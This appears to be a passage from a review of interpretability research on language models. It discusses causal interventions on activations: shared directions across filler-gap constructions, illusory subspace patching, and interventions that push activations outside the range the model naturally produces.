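In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied seven kinds of sentence in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, such as "It was the gazelle that the lion ate". In Pythia models, a direction trained on six of these kinds also worked on the seventh, with much larger effects than on two unrelated grammatical tasks.

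Frequency seemed to matter. *Filling in the Mechanisms (2026)* describes frequent constructions, such as questions with "who" or "what", as sources for infrequent ones, such as "Actually, the boy, the man liked". This resembles small classes using the directions of large ones, with size measured by frequency. But each construction had a single direction at a given place in the model, and the angle between two directions is the same in either order, so the asymmetry must come from something else. Training may have found better directions for frequent constructions, or rare constructions may respond more strongly to any change. Seven constructions are also too few to separate the effects of frequency from those of grammar.

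### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can create an activation that the model never produces by itself. If a class fills a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, shift activations away from those the model naturally produces.

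*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a swap can succeed for the wrong reason. For example, two inputs might have activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Later layers ignore the first coordinate, and the second is always 0 but would change the output if it weren't. Swapping along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output then changes as if the direction held the property, although the model normally uses neither that direction nor the second coordinate for it.

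Methods that search for directions that change the output are especially prone to this problem. Principal component analysis would not pick the diagonal here, because the inputs vary only along the first coordinate. Makelov and colleagues also argue that the problem is less likely in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Feucht and colleagues made their arithmetic swaps there. But in a separate test, they had to multiply directions learned from addition by ten to steer the answers, so that test is weaker evidence about how the model works when those directions have their normal strength.

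Replacing a subspace's contents with an average is not always safe either. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, two activations both count as class A, but the network does not assign their average to class A.

For the atomic and compositional answers, the most serious ambiguity arises when removing directions damages several classes at once. The classes may share those directions, or the unusual activation may have disrupted later layers that all of them need. A removal that causes no damage is also ambiguous, since the model may have a backup that becomes active only after the removal. Partial removals and swaps between members of the same class help because they keep activations closer to normal. Swaps between classes are more convincing when the resulting activations are close to ones the model produces naturally.

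This check is especially direct for embeddings, because the normal range is just the list of stored vectors. If "plural" is a shared part, moving it from "cats" to "dog" should give a vector close to the embedding of "dogs". If the result is far from every token's embedding, a change in the model's output is hard to interpret.
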